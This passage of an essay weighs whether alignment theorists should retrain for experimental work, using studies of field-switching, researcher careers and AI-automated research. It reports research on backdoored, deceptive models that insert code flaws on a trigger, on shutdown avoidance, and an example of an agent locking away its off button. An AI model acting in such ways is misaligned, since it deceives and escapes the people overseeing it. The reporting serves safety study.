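The move into COVID-19 research is the nearest parallel to a theorist retraining because timelines look short. In both cases, researchers move because a problem has become urgent, whether or not they are suited to it. Nobody had a head start on COVID-19 itself in 2020, but researchers from nearby fields brought methods that worked, and newcomers from distant fields did worse. This weakens the common reassurance that alignment is too young for anyone to have much of a head start, because alignment experiments depend on machine-learning engineering, which is much older than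 alignment research. The comparison favours the theorist in one respect, because the COVID-19 papers came out within months of the move, when the newcomers were least experienced.

The penalty persisted when researchers brought in new co-authors, worked in larger teams or had funding, and it appeared at every career stage. This is a reason not to expect too much from pairing a theorist with an engineer. But pairing may still reduce the penalty, and a theorist in such a pair goes on doing mostly theory, so the pivot should be smaller to begin with. Dashun Wang, one of the study's leaders, told Physics World that changing direction puts researchers at a disadvantage "at least initially". He recommends that institutions give newcomers protected time or pair them with established scholars, and that researchers anchor new work in the conventions of either their old field or their new one.

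The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, had one evaluator review an earlier version of the study. According to Kao and Reinstein (2025), *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, the evaluator praised the study's data and breadth but thought it explored the benefits of pivoting too little. The evaluator also suggested that rewards for distant work might arrive late, that journals' preferences might have changed, and that distance would be better measured by field than by journal.

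The last concern seems the least damaging. Hill and colleagues also analysed 1.7 million US patents, measuring distance by official technology codes, and found a similar decline. Late recognition is a more serious problem for the study's conclusions, because work that takes years to be recognised may be just as good. But for an alignment researcher with little time, part of that delay is a real loss, because a result that nobody notices before the critical period can't reduce the risk much.

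*Nature* responded with an editorial urging institutions to encourage and reward exploration, according to Academica's summary, *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*. Better rewards might persuade more people to change fields, but they would not by themselves improve a newcomer's experiments.

### From single papers to second careers

Hill and colleagues ranked each paper against others from the same field and year, so a researcher who moved from a trivial subject to a vital one got no credit for the improvement. For Researcher A, who could produce 10 units of theory or 8 of experiments in a year, the pivot penalty lowers the 8 but doesn't change v, the value of theory relative to experiments. The COVID-19 premium is closer to a change in v, though it measures other scientists' attention, not lives saved. Citations also depend partly on an author's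 reputation and contacts, which newcomers lack. To the extent that this explains the penalty, changing fields reduces the usefulness of their work less than it reduces their citations.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that the study scores individual works. The theorist in the example scored 0.72 for a paper that cited only the machine-learning journal. If that paper contained 24 citations, the theorist's record would then have 24 citations to the logic journal and 31 to the machine-learning journal, and a second paper of the same kind would score about 0.21. Somebody who moves and stays therefore soon stops counting as a pivoter. The scores don't show whether that person's work also recovers, which would take evidence from people who stayed in their new field.

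*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) analysed 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at a large public university, 38.5% of which were for a different subject from the applicant's last degree. After allowing for grades and other differences, an average-sized change of subject was associated with a 5.3% lower chance of admission. Those who changed subject and enrolled also took longer to finish, with a 10.7% lower rate of graduating at any given time.

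But Xiang and colleagues found no significant difference in how many papers the students published after enrolling, or in how often others cited those papers. This is probably not because the students who pivoted were stronger to begin with, since applicants who pivoted had slightly lower undergraduate grades, although those admitted had passed a somewhat harder test. The result suggests that the penalty can fade with training, but a PhD provides several years of supervised training, which a theorist who expects a transition in 2027 can't count on.

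Evidence on career stage makes it risky to assume that a recent graduate will find the move to empirical work easier than a professor will. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* found that the most productive scientists switched less than average during the first 12 years of their careers and more than average later. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* found that biomedical researchers got about 25.7% more impact per paper when they became one standard deviation more specialised, and that the benefit was smaller for experienced researchers. Both findings are correlations, and one possible explanation for the first is that young researchers switch when their topic is too hard to make progress on.

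The best case for moving comes from machine learning. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet recognised images far better than rival programs, and deep learning soon displaced the statistical methods in which many researchers had specialised. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) followed 5,359 researchers who had published at either of the field's two main conferences in the preceding decade. It scored the text of each researcher's new papers from 0 to 100 for similarity to their earlier ones.

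After 2013, researchers who stayed closer to their earlier work published more papers, but those papers were cited less. Each 10-point increase in similarity to earlier work was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year and a citation rank 1.77 percentile points lower among papers from the same conference and year.

Bao and colleagues found almost no benefit from moving in 2013–2015, but the benefit then grew until 2022. Researchers who stayed closer to their earlier work still scored higher when Bao and colleagues multiplied the number of papers by their citation percentile, because the movers' lower output outweighed their higher impact. That calculation treats two papers of middling rank as equal to one at the very top, which may be the wrong weighting for alignment. The researchers who had moved furthest from their earlier work were the most likely to reach the top 5% or 10% in a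 given year. A theorist who thinks a few outstanding results matter more than a steady supply has some reason to move too.

Bao and colleagues acknowledge that the people who moved furthest may have been those whose skills transferred best. When they matched 926 pairs of researchers with similar records before 2013, the persistent researchers published about 0.84 more papers a year than those who moved. Their impact was only about one percentile point lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence that moving reduces output therefore seems stronger than the evidence that it increases impact. All these researchers had already published in machine learning, so a logician who has never trained a model would have further to move than they did.

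### What mathematicians lost by moving, and what scientists ask for it

Mathematicians are a better match for theorists, and the collapse of the Soviet Union made many of them reconsider their fields. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after 1992, about a third of them to the United States. They were concentrated in certain subjects, such as differential equations, so some American mathematicians faced heavy competition and others hardly any. Borjas and Doran (2015), in *Cognitive Mobility*, used this difference to study movement between subfields. They divided the fields into two groups, the ten in which Soviet mathematicians published most and the other 63.

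American mathematicians moved away from the fields where the Soviet newcomers were concentrated. Before the influx, those who had started in one of the ten Soviet-heavy fields had a 30–35% chance of writing any later paper outside that group. By 2005 the chance was about 50%. Mathematicians who had started in other fields did not move towards the newcomers' fields, even though they could have learned from them.

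Borjas and Doran also measured the time between one paper and the next. The table gives the average in years.

| Starting point | Next paper in the same group, before 1992 | Next paper in the other group, before 1992 | First-ever paper in the other group, before 1992 | First-ever paper in the other group, after the influx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet-heavy fields | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| Other fields | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.4 |

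An ordinary change of group before 1992 therefore slowed a mathematician's publishing only a little. A mathematician who always took 1.2 years per paper instead of 1.0 would publish about 17% fewer papers a year, and one who took 1.1 years instead of 0.8 would publish about 27% fewer. Many of these moves were between fields that the mathematician already knew.

Entering a new group for the first time took much longer, but the raw averages exaggerate the difference. A prolific mathematician contributes dozens of short gaps to the averages for ordinary papers but at most one gap to those for first moves, so the first-move averages give more weight to people who publish slowly anyway. All the gaps also include the time that journals take to publish.

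The increase after the influx is harder to dismiss. When Borjas and Doran compared mathematicians with themselves and allowed for changes over time, the delay on entering a new field still grew by about a year more for those leaving the Soviet-heavy fields than for the others. They interpret this as congestion, because many people were trying to leave one narrow area for another at once. Theorists who all retrain in response to the same forecast could face a similar problem if they compete for the same few mentors and jobs.

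Prolific mathematicians in the Soviet-heavy fields were less likely to leave. For those publishing about 3.5 papers a year, around the top 1%, the influx had almost no effect on the chance of entering a new field. Able mathematicians who did move suffered a smaller extra delay, so Borjas and Doran think it more likely that the best people stayed because they gained the most from their new Soviet colleagues than because moving would have set them back the most. This is mildly encouraging about how much time a strong theorist would lose by retraining.

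Scientists seem to need a large incentive to change direction. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes invites grant applications on a particular topic, and scientists must decide whether the chance of funding justifies adjusting their research. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these decisions to infer how much money would persuade scientists to move. In LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), he estimates that a 30% change in a scientist's work, which is common in his data, would take roughly $4 million in expected funding. None of the NIH's common types of grant pays that much. According to the American Economic Association's summary, scientists were much more responsive to invitations close to their ongoing work.

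An earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), used standard deviations to measure change. A change of one standard deviation, which Myers described as qualitatively small, required four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

These sums can't be converted into a percentage of lost output. A biomedical scientist who demands $4 million may be allowing for new equipment and staff, the risk of failure, or a dislike of the new topic. A theorist who believes that AI may soon take control from humans has a strong reason to move that most of Myers's scientists lacked, and may need only a salary and some computing time. The estimate is more useful as evidence that people who know their own work well expect to lose a lot by moving. Myers also found that the benefits of targeted grants may outweigh their extra cost, because more productive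 scientists pursue them. That differs from the pattern among the mathematicians, and it gives funders some hope that a well-funded call for alignment experiments would attract capable people.

### The discount on early output

A reasonable estimate is that researchers who switch fields produce 20% to 60% less in roughly their first two years than they would once settled in the new field. Those two years exclude retraining, the initial months in which they produce little of value. No study has measured this drop for alignment, so the range is a judgement based on moves between other fields.

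The low end comes from the mathematicians, who published 17–27% fewer papers a year when they changed groups of fields. It fits a theorist who moves to theory about neural networks or pairs with an engineer, since both moves use most of the same skills. The high end comes from the pivot penalty study, in which researchers were about 55% less likely to produce a highly cited paper when the work was furthest from their previous research than when it was closest. That figure fits a theorist who has never trained models and goes straight into full-time experiments.

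The loss could be higher, at about 70%, if the 35% lower publication rate came on top of the 55% fall. But peer reviewers may reject newcomers partly because they are unfamiliar, and alignment researchers often read and use work that no journal has accepted. Writing a highly cited paper is also a high bar, and changing fields probably does less harm to ordinary useful experiments. For a theorist who can already program a little and has an experienced supervisor, a 40% loss seems a reasonable working estimate.

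Researcher A would then produce 4.8 units of experiments a year at first instead of 8, with a range of 3.2 to 6.4. If A expected only those early years to count, A should leave theory only if v were below 0.48 (range 0.32 to 0.64), rather than below 0.8. With more time, A could make up the loss once settled, and the threshold would move back towards 0.8. Short timelines may lower the value of theory, but they also leave a switcher less time to make up for the output lost by moving.

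## Alignment theorists and mathematicians who have switched

The estimate that switching reduces a researcher's early output by 20% to 60% comes from other fields. Some alignment researchers have switched from theory to empirical work, and their careers show how long it took and which theoretical skills they kept using.

### From theory to experiments

Alex Turner started with theorems about power. In a 2021 conference paper, he and his colleagues asked which actions are best for most of the goals an agent might have. Suppose an agent must choose between a door to a single room and a door to a corridor with three rooms, and must stay in the room it picks. If each of the four rooms is equally likely to suit the agent's goal best, the corridor is the right choice for three-quarters of goals. If the single room stands for being switched off, the agent has a reason to avoid being switched off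 under most goals.

The proof relies on symmetry. For any goal that makes the single room best, swapping that room's value with the value of each corridor room in turn gives three goals for which the corridor is better. Turner's group extended the argument to a broad class of decision problems.

Turner's theorems assume an agent that always takes the best possible action, which trained neural networks generally don't do. He came to see this as a serious limit on his results. In 2022 he argued that rewards during training strengthen certain habits in a network, and that pursuing reward need not be one of them. Finding out what a trained network does pursue required examining its internals.

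In March 2023, about 15 months after the conference, Turner and several people he was mentoring published a study of a small network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. They recorded the network's internal activity in a maze with the cheese and in the same maze without it. When they subtracted the difference between the two from the activity as the network ran, the network largely ignored the cheese. Two months later they tried something similar on the language model GPT-2 XL. They subtracted its internal activity for the word "Hate" from its activity for "Love", and added the result to its activity while it continued another sentence. The continuations became more affectionate. Researchers call this activation steering, and it needs no further training of the model.

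Steering requires little mathematics beyond subtraction. Turner seems to have kept from theory the question of what it means for a network to have a goal, along with dissatisfaction at his earlier answer. He also had a head start that many theorists lack. By 2020 he had trained agents in a simulated world to avoid side effects, so a logician who has never trained a model may need more than 15 months.

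Evan Hubinger wrote about deceptive alignment as a theorist and later studied it experimentally. At MIRI in 2019, he was the lead author of a paper on learned optimisation, the possibility that a trained model itself searches for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the one its developers intended. The paper described deceptive alignment, in which such a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own goal later, but at the time nobody had a model like that to study.

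Hubinger joined Anthropic in early 2023. A year later, he and more than 30 colleagues published an experiment on models they had deliberately trained to be deceptive. The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. This behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training against prompts that provoked it taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

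Hubinger's earlier work had given him a clear idea of which model to build and what to test. The experiment made part of a theoretical argument testable, about four and a half years after the original paper. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces deceptive models, because the group built the deception into the model. Hubinger was also a good programmer before he switched, and had created a programming language called Coconut.

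MIRI's own turn to engineering-heavy research in 2017 went worse. In late 2020 its director, Nate Soares, wrote that the work had largely failed, because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. The failure is hard to learn from because MIRI kept most of the work private, so outsiders can't tell whether it failed because theorists made poor engineers or because the idea was poor.

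### Back to theory, and into it from physics

Paul Christiano has moved in both directions between theory and empirical work. He trained in theoretical computer science and worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026) calls this a key technique behind ChatGPT. The first results came in 2017, within months of his arrival. In one, a simulated robot learned to backflip from about 900 human judgements of which of two short clips looked better. Christiano had already been thinking about how to train a system towards a goal that nobody can write down as a formula, and his co-authors included experienced machine-learning researchers.

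Christiano then left to found the Alignment Research Center (ARC). He has since come to think there is much less time available. Patel, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, a 2023 interview, describes his timelines as relatively modest, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040. In his 2026 lectures, which Wiblin introduces, Christiano warned that an out-of-control swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as the following year. Yet he made theory his main job again in 2026, after two years leading safety work at the US government's AI agency.

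Christiano's career shows that not everyone who comes to believe in short timelines moves towards experiments. It is weaker evidence that other theorists should stay in theory. He went back to the kind of work he had trained for, at an organisation he had founded, so he had little to relearn. He also knows from experience what experimental work can do, while most theorists have to guess.

Michael Winer, who explained ARC's reasons for studying networks during training, came from physics. Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, which relays a New York Times profile, reports that he gave up a promising career in 2024 to join ARC, then a group of eight. Two years later he was still filling whiteboards with equations, so his daily work had changed little even though his subject was completely different. Winer believes he is working on the last important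 mathematical problem of his career.

### Jacob Tsimerman

Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made the most prominent move of 2026. On 23 July he received the Fields Medal, perhaps the most prestigious prize in mathematics, and announced at a press conference the same day that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He told Understanding AI that he wanted to use the publicity to direct people into AI safety (*Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*).

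He had been moving away from pure mathematics for some time. According to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he expects AI to do mathematics better than mathematicians within two years. He had stopped taking graduate students because he feared he was preparing them for a career that might not exist. Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026) reports that he had waited for years to see whether the technology would become as useful as some researchers claimed. Then he watched it solve problems he might have worked on himself.

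Jacob Tsimerman's interest in AI's risks also came before the medal. In 2025 he and Andrew Critch, who analysed the program FairBot, published a classification of ways AI could lead to the death of nearly everyone. In some, AI systems attack people deliberately, while in others they are indifferent to people and, for example, crowd out food production. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* reports that he told the Toronto Star the best place for him to work on safety was inside a machine-learning laboratory.

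Tsimerman had a low opinion of current practice. According to Qubit, he said developers ask a model to behave, check whether it does, and stop there if it behaves for long enough. He wanted stricter controlled tests in which a model cannot carry out certain operations until another condition is met, though he admitted that this is much easier said than done. Globes' *כוכב המתמטיקה שחושש מבינה מלאכותית אך הצטרף ל־OpenAI* (2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal profile, adds the question of how to prove mathematically that AI systems are not secretly plotting. He planned to work on theory applied to real systems and had no stated plan to become an experimenter.

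Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, reported on 8 September that Tsimerman would be scientific director of a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI). The institute plans to bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from people who build advanced models. Jackson, in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, writes that Tsimerman founded it with Critch instead of taking the OpenAI job, with an initial $10 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Hemmadi writes that Tsimerman took leave from Toronto to work at OpenAI. mathbabe's *AI Skeptics* (2026) still described him on 26 August as moving to the company, so if he did start there, he can't have stayed long.

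Jacob Tsimerman, the best-known mathematician to announce a switch to an AI laboratory, was setting up MAISI, an institute for theorists, within seven weeks of the announcement. In Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, he explains that nobody yet has the right ideas for making superintelligence safe, and that mathematicians are comfortable working without answers. He wants to use the numbers inside a neural network to work out what it has learned and how it makes decisions. MAISI will publish through lecture notes and blogs when peer review would be too slow, and Tsimerman says it would be thrilled if someone else solved the problem first.

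It is too early to judge the move by results. Since July his main visible work has been creating an institution and arguing publicly for it, including in his article *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, which Time published on 30 November. MAISI's first full semester begins in January 2027. He forecasts that AI will be better than mathematicians at their work about 18 months after that.

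His earlier career suggests what skill he hopes to transfer. He likes to learn the methods of one area and apply them in another where they are useful but nobody has used them. His work on the symmetries of certain special points supplied what another mathematician's method needed to prove an important case of the André-Oort conjecture, which links arithmetic to geometry. He later used tools from that work in Hodge theory, another part of geometry, to help prove a conjecture from the 1970s.

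These transfers were slow even for him. He spent his first eight months at Princeton reading, then begged his supervisor for a concrete problem. He took up the André-Oort conjecture as a graduate student and completed the proof with two colleagues in 2021, more than a decade later. A theorist with only a few years can ask for a concrete problem early, as he did, but doesn't have a decade to work on it.

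### When a switch adds to capabilities

An academic mathematician complained in an online forum in 2026 that eminent colleagues, some of whom had run leading research groups for decades, were joining OpenAI without having considered the risk of extinction for even five minutes. The mathematician expected many more to follow. A year earlier, colleagues had responded to talk of extinction with incredulous stares. Now they also asked what they should do, and the mathematician had no good answer. The mathematician exempted Tsimerman, the only other academic mathematician they knew of who wrote about the danger.

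The mathematician mainly wanted to persuade colleagues not to help build more capable AI, and recruiting them to alignment was a more ambitious, secondary goal. Conversations had persuaded about 20 friends and colleagues that the chance of catastrophe was above 5%, but they depended on existing trust and would be hard to repeat with strangers. One reader suggested that mathematicians may underrate the danger because it is difficult to make a mathematical problem worse by working on it, so their training doesn't prepare them for AI, where well-intentioned work can make the situation worse.

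The complaint is based on one person's unnamed acquaintances. But mathematicians at AI companies do work on things other than safety. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, Levent Alpoge of Anthropic and an academic colleague released AI-assisted work on equations related to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluids. Hours later, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier-Stokes problem. Twenty-five Fields medallists then warned in a letter that the companies' race to solve such problems could do lasting harm to mathematics. They were concerned about human understanding and didn't claim that the race makes AI more dangerous. Still, mathematicians who set problems or check proofs for a company may help to train more capable models, whatever their reasons for joining.

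Safety research can have the same effect. Christiano and his colleagues developed training with human feedback to make models do what people want, and it also helped turn language models into a very popular product. A theorist who joins a safety team also risks being reassigned. OpenAI announced a team for aligning superhuman AI in July 2023 and disbanded it in May 2024, moving some of its members to other groups.

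Even a modest risk of ending up in capabilities work can reverse a close decision to switch. Researcher A produces about 4.8 units of experiments a year soon after switching. If a unit of theory is worth 0.4 units of experiments, a year of A's theory is worth 4, so A should switch. Now suppose A has a probability p of ending up in capabilities work. If that work is worthless for safety, the switch is worth 4.8 × (1 − p), and A should stay once p exceeds about 17%. If it does as much harm as the same amount of safety work does good, the switch is worth 4.8 × (1 − 2p), and the limit is about 8%. If A's theory were worth only half as much, the limits would rise to about 58% and 29%.

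Tsimerman's eventual arrangement reduces this risk, because MAISI will work with OpenAI and other laboratories from outside. Taking leave from a university also helps, because it is easier to resign with a post to return to. Pay increases the risk, because share options give employees a personal stake in their company's growth, and AI companies offer them on a scale no university can match. The main argument for accepting the risk is access to unreleased models, which matters much more for testing and monitoring than for most theory.

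### Retraining programmes and the failures nobody sees

Most theorists can't expect a laboratory or a donor to create a post to suit them, but several programmes offer a more ordinary route. MATS, one of the largest, offers seminars and a mentored independent research project in Berkeley, generally for 40 hours a week. Its summer 2026 round offered 120 people places for 12 weeks, with six more months for some. Turner's mentees on the maze study came through MATS.

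The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) teaches the machine-learning engineering that a theorist is most likely to lack, usually in four to five weeks. Longterm Wiki's *Conjecture — AI Safety Technical Program* records a grant of $223,569 towards ARENA. In late 2025, the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute ran a more theoretical six-week program, *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*, for mathematicians who wanted to contribute but didn't know where to start.

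Few people can finish changing fields in 12 weeks. According to Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*, MIRI received $150,000 to help programmers and other technical people retrain, and expected each of them to need three to six months. A 12-week programme covers only the low end of that range. MAISI's visiting professors may likewise become productive just as their semester ends, though they will have less to learn if they stay with theory.

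Programmes advertise the participants who did well and don't ask for testimonials from those who never found a job. MATS lists former participants who now work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, and others who founded research groups. AI Safety Camp, which helps people try out research from outside the main hubs, quoted a former participant in a fundraising appeal. This person guessed that without the camp they would have started full-time work in the field at least a year later, which is a long delay when timelines are short.

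In 2024, MATS surveyed participants from its first four rounds, and 72, or 46%, replied. Of those, 78% were doing alignment research, either in a job or independently, and one person was working on AI capabilities. The share of all participants doing alignment research could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of those who didn't reply were doing it, to about 90%, if all of them were. The survey suggests that few participants move into capabilities work, but people who had done so may have been less inclined to reply, and each person classified their own work.

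Even a complete survey would leave out applicants whom the programme rejected. The mathematical physicist who criticised ARC's agenda is one of the few to have described a rejection publicly, but was still moving into AI safety afterwards and may yet succeed. Other people leave after years in the field. One former alignment theorist, who had left a couple of years earlier, wrote in the same forum discussion that three times as much alignment research as was done in the past two decades would not come close to solving the problem. This theorist now wants mathematicians to work on increasing human intelligence.

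The successful careers are better evidence of how a switch can work than of how often it does. Turner, Hubinger and Christiano each published influential experiments within about a year and a half of turning to empirical work, but all three were unusually able and had skilled colleagues. The same three success stories would exist whether five theorists had tried to switch or 100. A theorist considering a programme would learn more by asking how many people with no machine-learning experience started it, and what all of them were doing a year later.

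## How AI that codes and proves theorems changes the comparison

A theorist who considered retraining in 2020 had to learn to write and debug training code before running a useful experiment. By 2026 AI agents could do much of that work, which makes switching easier. But they do it for everyone else too, so a newcomer's labour adds less than it used to. AI systems have also started to prove theorems that mathematicians had left open, so theory is getting easier too, and a theorist's own labour adds less. The comparison between theory and experiments now depends on which parts of each job still need a person.

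### Experiments with a score

Automated alignment research, in which AI systems do most of the work under human direction, has gone best on problems where attempts can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) picked ten known faults of language models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken opinions, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce it in a small open model. Each agent read a survey of published methods, proposed one of its own, wrote the code, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single processor and received a score. It then kept trying for up to 48 hours, and could read the other agents' results.

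The score came from three to five public benchmarks per fault. On each one, Chen and colleagues measured how far the new method closed the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result. A rise from 60% to 80%, for example, closes half the gap. They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so an agent couldn't do well by fixing one benchmark and neglecting the rest. A method that closed 50% of the gap on one benchmark and 2% on another would score 10% (the square root of 50 × 2), while an ordinary average would give 26%. The group also rejected methods that damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

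For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours devising a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and picking the highest of that many noisy scores overstates how good the winning method is.

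The difference in cost is harder to explain away. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, and they paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, and one researcher working for eight hours would cost $1,200. The agents' figure excludes the processors, but testing human ideas requires those too. People who could revise their ideas might match the agents, but they would have to work very quickly to compete on price. A theorist who retrains to find training methods that raise a benchmark score is entering the part of empirical work where labour is becoming cheapest.

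Somebody still has to choose the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should build the tests, let agents search for methods, and then refine what the agents find. They add that agents have no target when a fault is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark. One of their proposed remedies is better ways of estimating very small probabilities, a problem the Alignment Research Center approaches from theory. Automated experimenters could therefore make that kind of theory more valuable.

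### Experiments without a score

Agents did much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would answer a question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two machine-learning papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but were not yet public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data starts receiving a different kind of data. The agent got six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, and processors for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

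The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The organisers stepped in only to fix a fault in the software around the model, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft.

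The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents tested their most ambitious hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial data, and dropped them when these weak tests failed. Viet Nguyen, an author of the paper on tables, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal existed. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats but kept the design. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

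Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the submissions. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failings. This evidence is about mid-2026 and could soon be out of date, because the newer models they plan to test may do better.

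Evidence from other fields suggested that researchers who switch lose 20% to 60% of their output in the early years. Some of that loss comes from slow engineering, which agents can now take over, and some from poor judgement about what to test and what a result means. Suppose an experienced experimenter spends 70 hours on a project's engineering and 30 on judgement, while a newcomer takes twice as long on the engineering and 1.5 times as long on the judgement. The newcomer needs 185 hours per project instead of 100, and so produces 46% less. If agents do all the engineering, the newcomer needs 45 hours and the experienced experimenter 30, so the newcomer produces a third less.

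But if the newcomer takes three times as long on judgement, the gap grows from 57% to 67%. Agents help newcomers catch up only if engineering is their greater weakness. In both cases the newcomer finishes far more projects than before, but so does everyone else, and an extra experiment is worth less when there are already many.

It's unclear which case fits a typical theorist. Training in statistics or philosophy should help someone see that a few failed signals don't prove that no working signal exists. But people learn which surprising results are probably bugs mostly by running experiments, and a newcomer whose agents do all the engineering may be slow to learn this.

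### What machines can prove

AI mathematics advanced quickly in 2026. In May, OpenAI announced a disproof of a well-known conjecture about distances between points. In August, it announced ten more results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. On 6 October, it released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results, all from an unreleased model. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

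That is a success rate of about 9% on problems mathematicians had not solved. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000. They report that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%.

Many of the claims have not yet been checked. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that OpenAI had formalized the main results of 300 of 719 manuscripts, or about 42%, in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. OpenAI had originally released 722 manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that it withdrew three because one had a sign error and the other two relied on that paper. The company also corrected 14 more. In late November, Infobae's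 *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave the share in Lean as about 42%. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but worried that the unchecked majority might contain serious errors.

Even a proof that passes in Lean establishes only the statement as written in Lean. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A mismatch can go unnoticed, as happened with OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, announced in September. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem,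 and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch is probably harmless, but mathematicians took four weeks to publish it, even though the proof was one of the most closely watched in the world.

How much of this is new thinking is disputed. In August 2026 Scientific American described an earlier result whose key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called it "creative and at the same time elementary". Patiently combining known ideas can achieve a lot, but several mathematicians suspect that the model is doing more. Infobae reports that they doubt anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions the model answered, which were very specific or contradicted what experts believed. They suggested that the model poses its own problems. OpenAI did not answer a reporter's question about this.

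In 2024, some people in the alignment field argued that fast progress in machine proof would give theoretical alignment a second chance. If theory had fallen behind because a few people were proving theorems slowly, machines could do more of that work. Machine proof has since progressed quickly, but whether this helps theoretical alignment catch up depends on whether a lack of proofs was what held it back.

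### Proving a theorem and choosing a definition

Suppose a theorist wants an agent that people can switch off, and defines it as an agent that stops whenever somebody presses its off button. An AI system might prove in an afternoon that some design meets this definition, and the proof checker Lean might accept every step. But an agent that locks the door to the room with the button also meets the definition, since nobody can press it.

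The theorist could add that the agent must never change the chance of somebody pressing the button. That rules out locking the door, but it also stops the agent from reporting its own faults, because a report would make people more likely to switch it off. Both definitions are precise enough for a proof checker to accept, so a person, or a machine that understands what people want from an off button, has to notice that each one defines the wrong thing.

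Much of agent foundations consists of this kind of work. In logical induction, for example, deciding that no trader should be able to make unlimited profits at bounded risk was arguably as important as constructing prices that ensure this. But some theoretical problems are already precise enough for a theorem-proving system to attempt, such as Levine's question about how far two programs must search before they cooperate.

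Machine proof can still help with definitions. A theorist could ask for the strangest agent that satisfies each new definition and get an example the same day. In the months it used to take to work out the consequences of one definition, they could try dozens, which would give theory some of the quick feedback that experimenters have. This would make theorists who are good at definitions much more productive. Those whose main talent is finding proofs would face the same cheap competition from AI as the researchers in Chen and colleagues' study.

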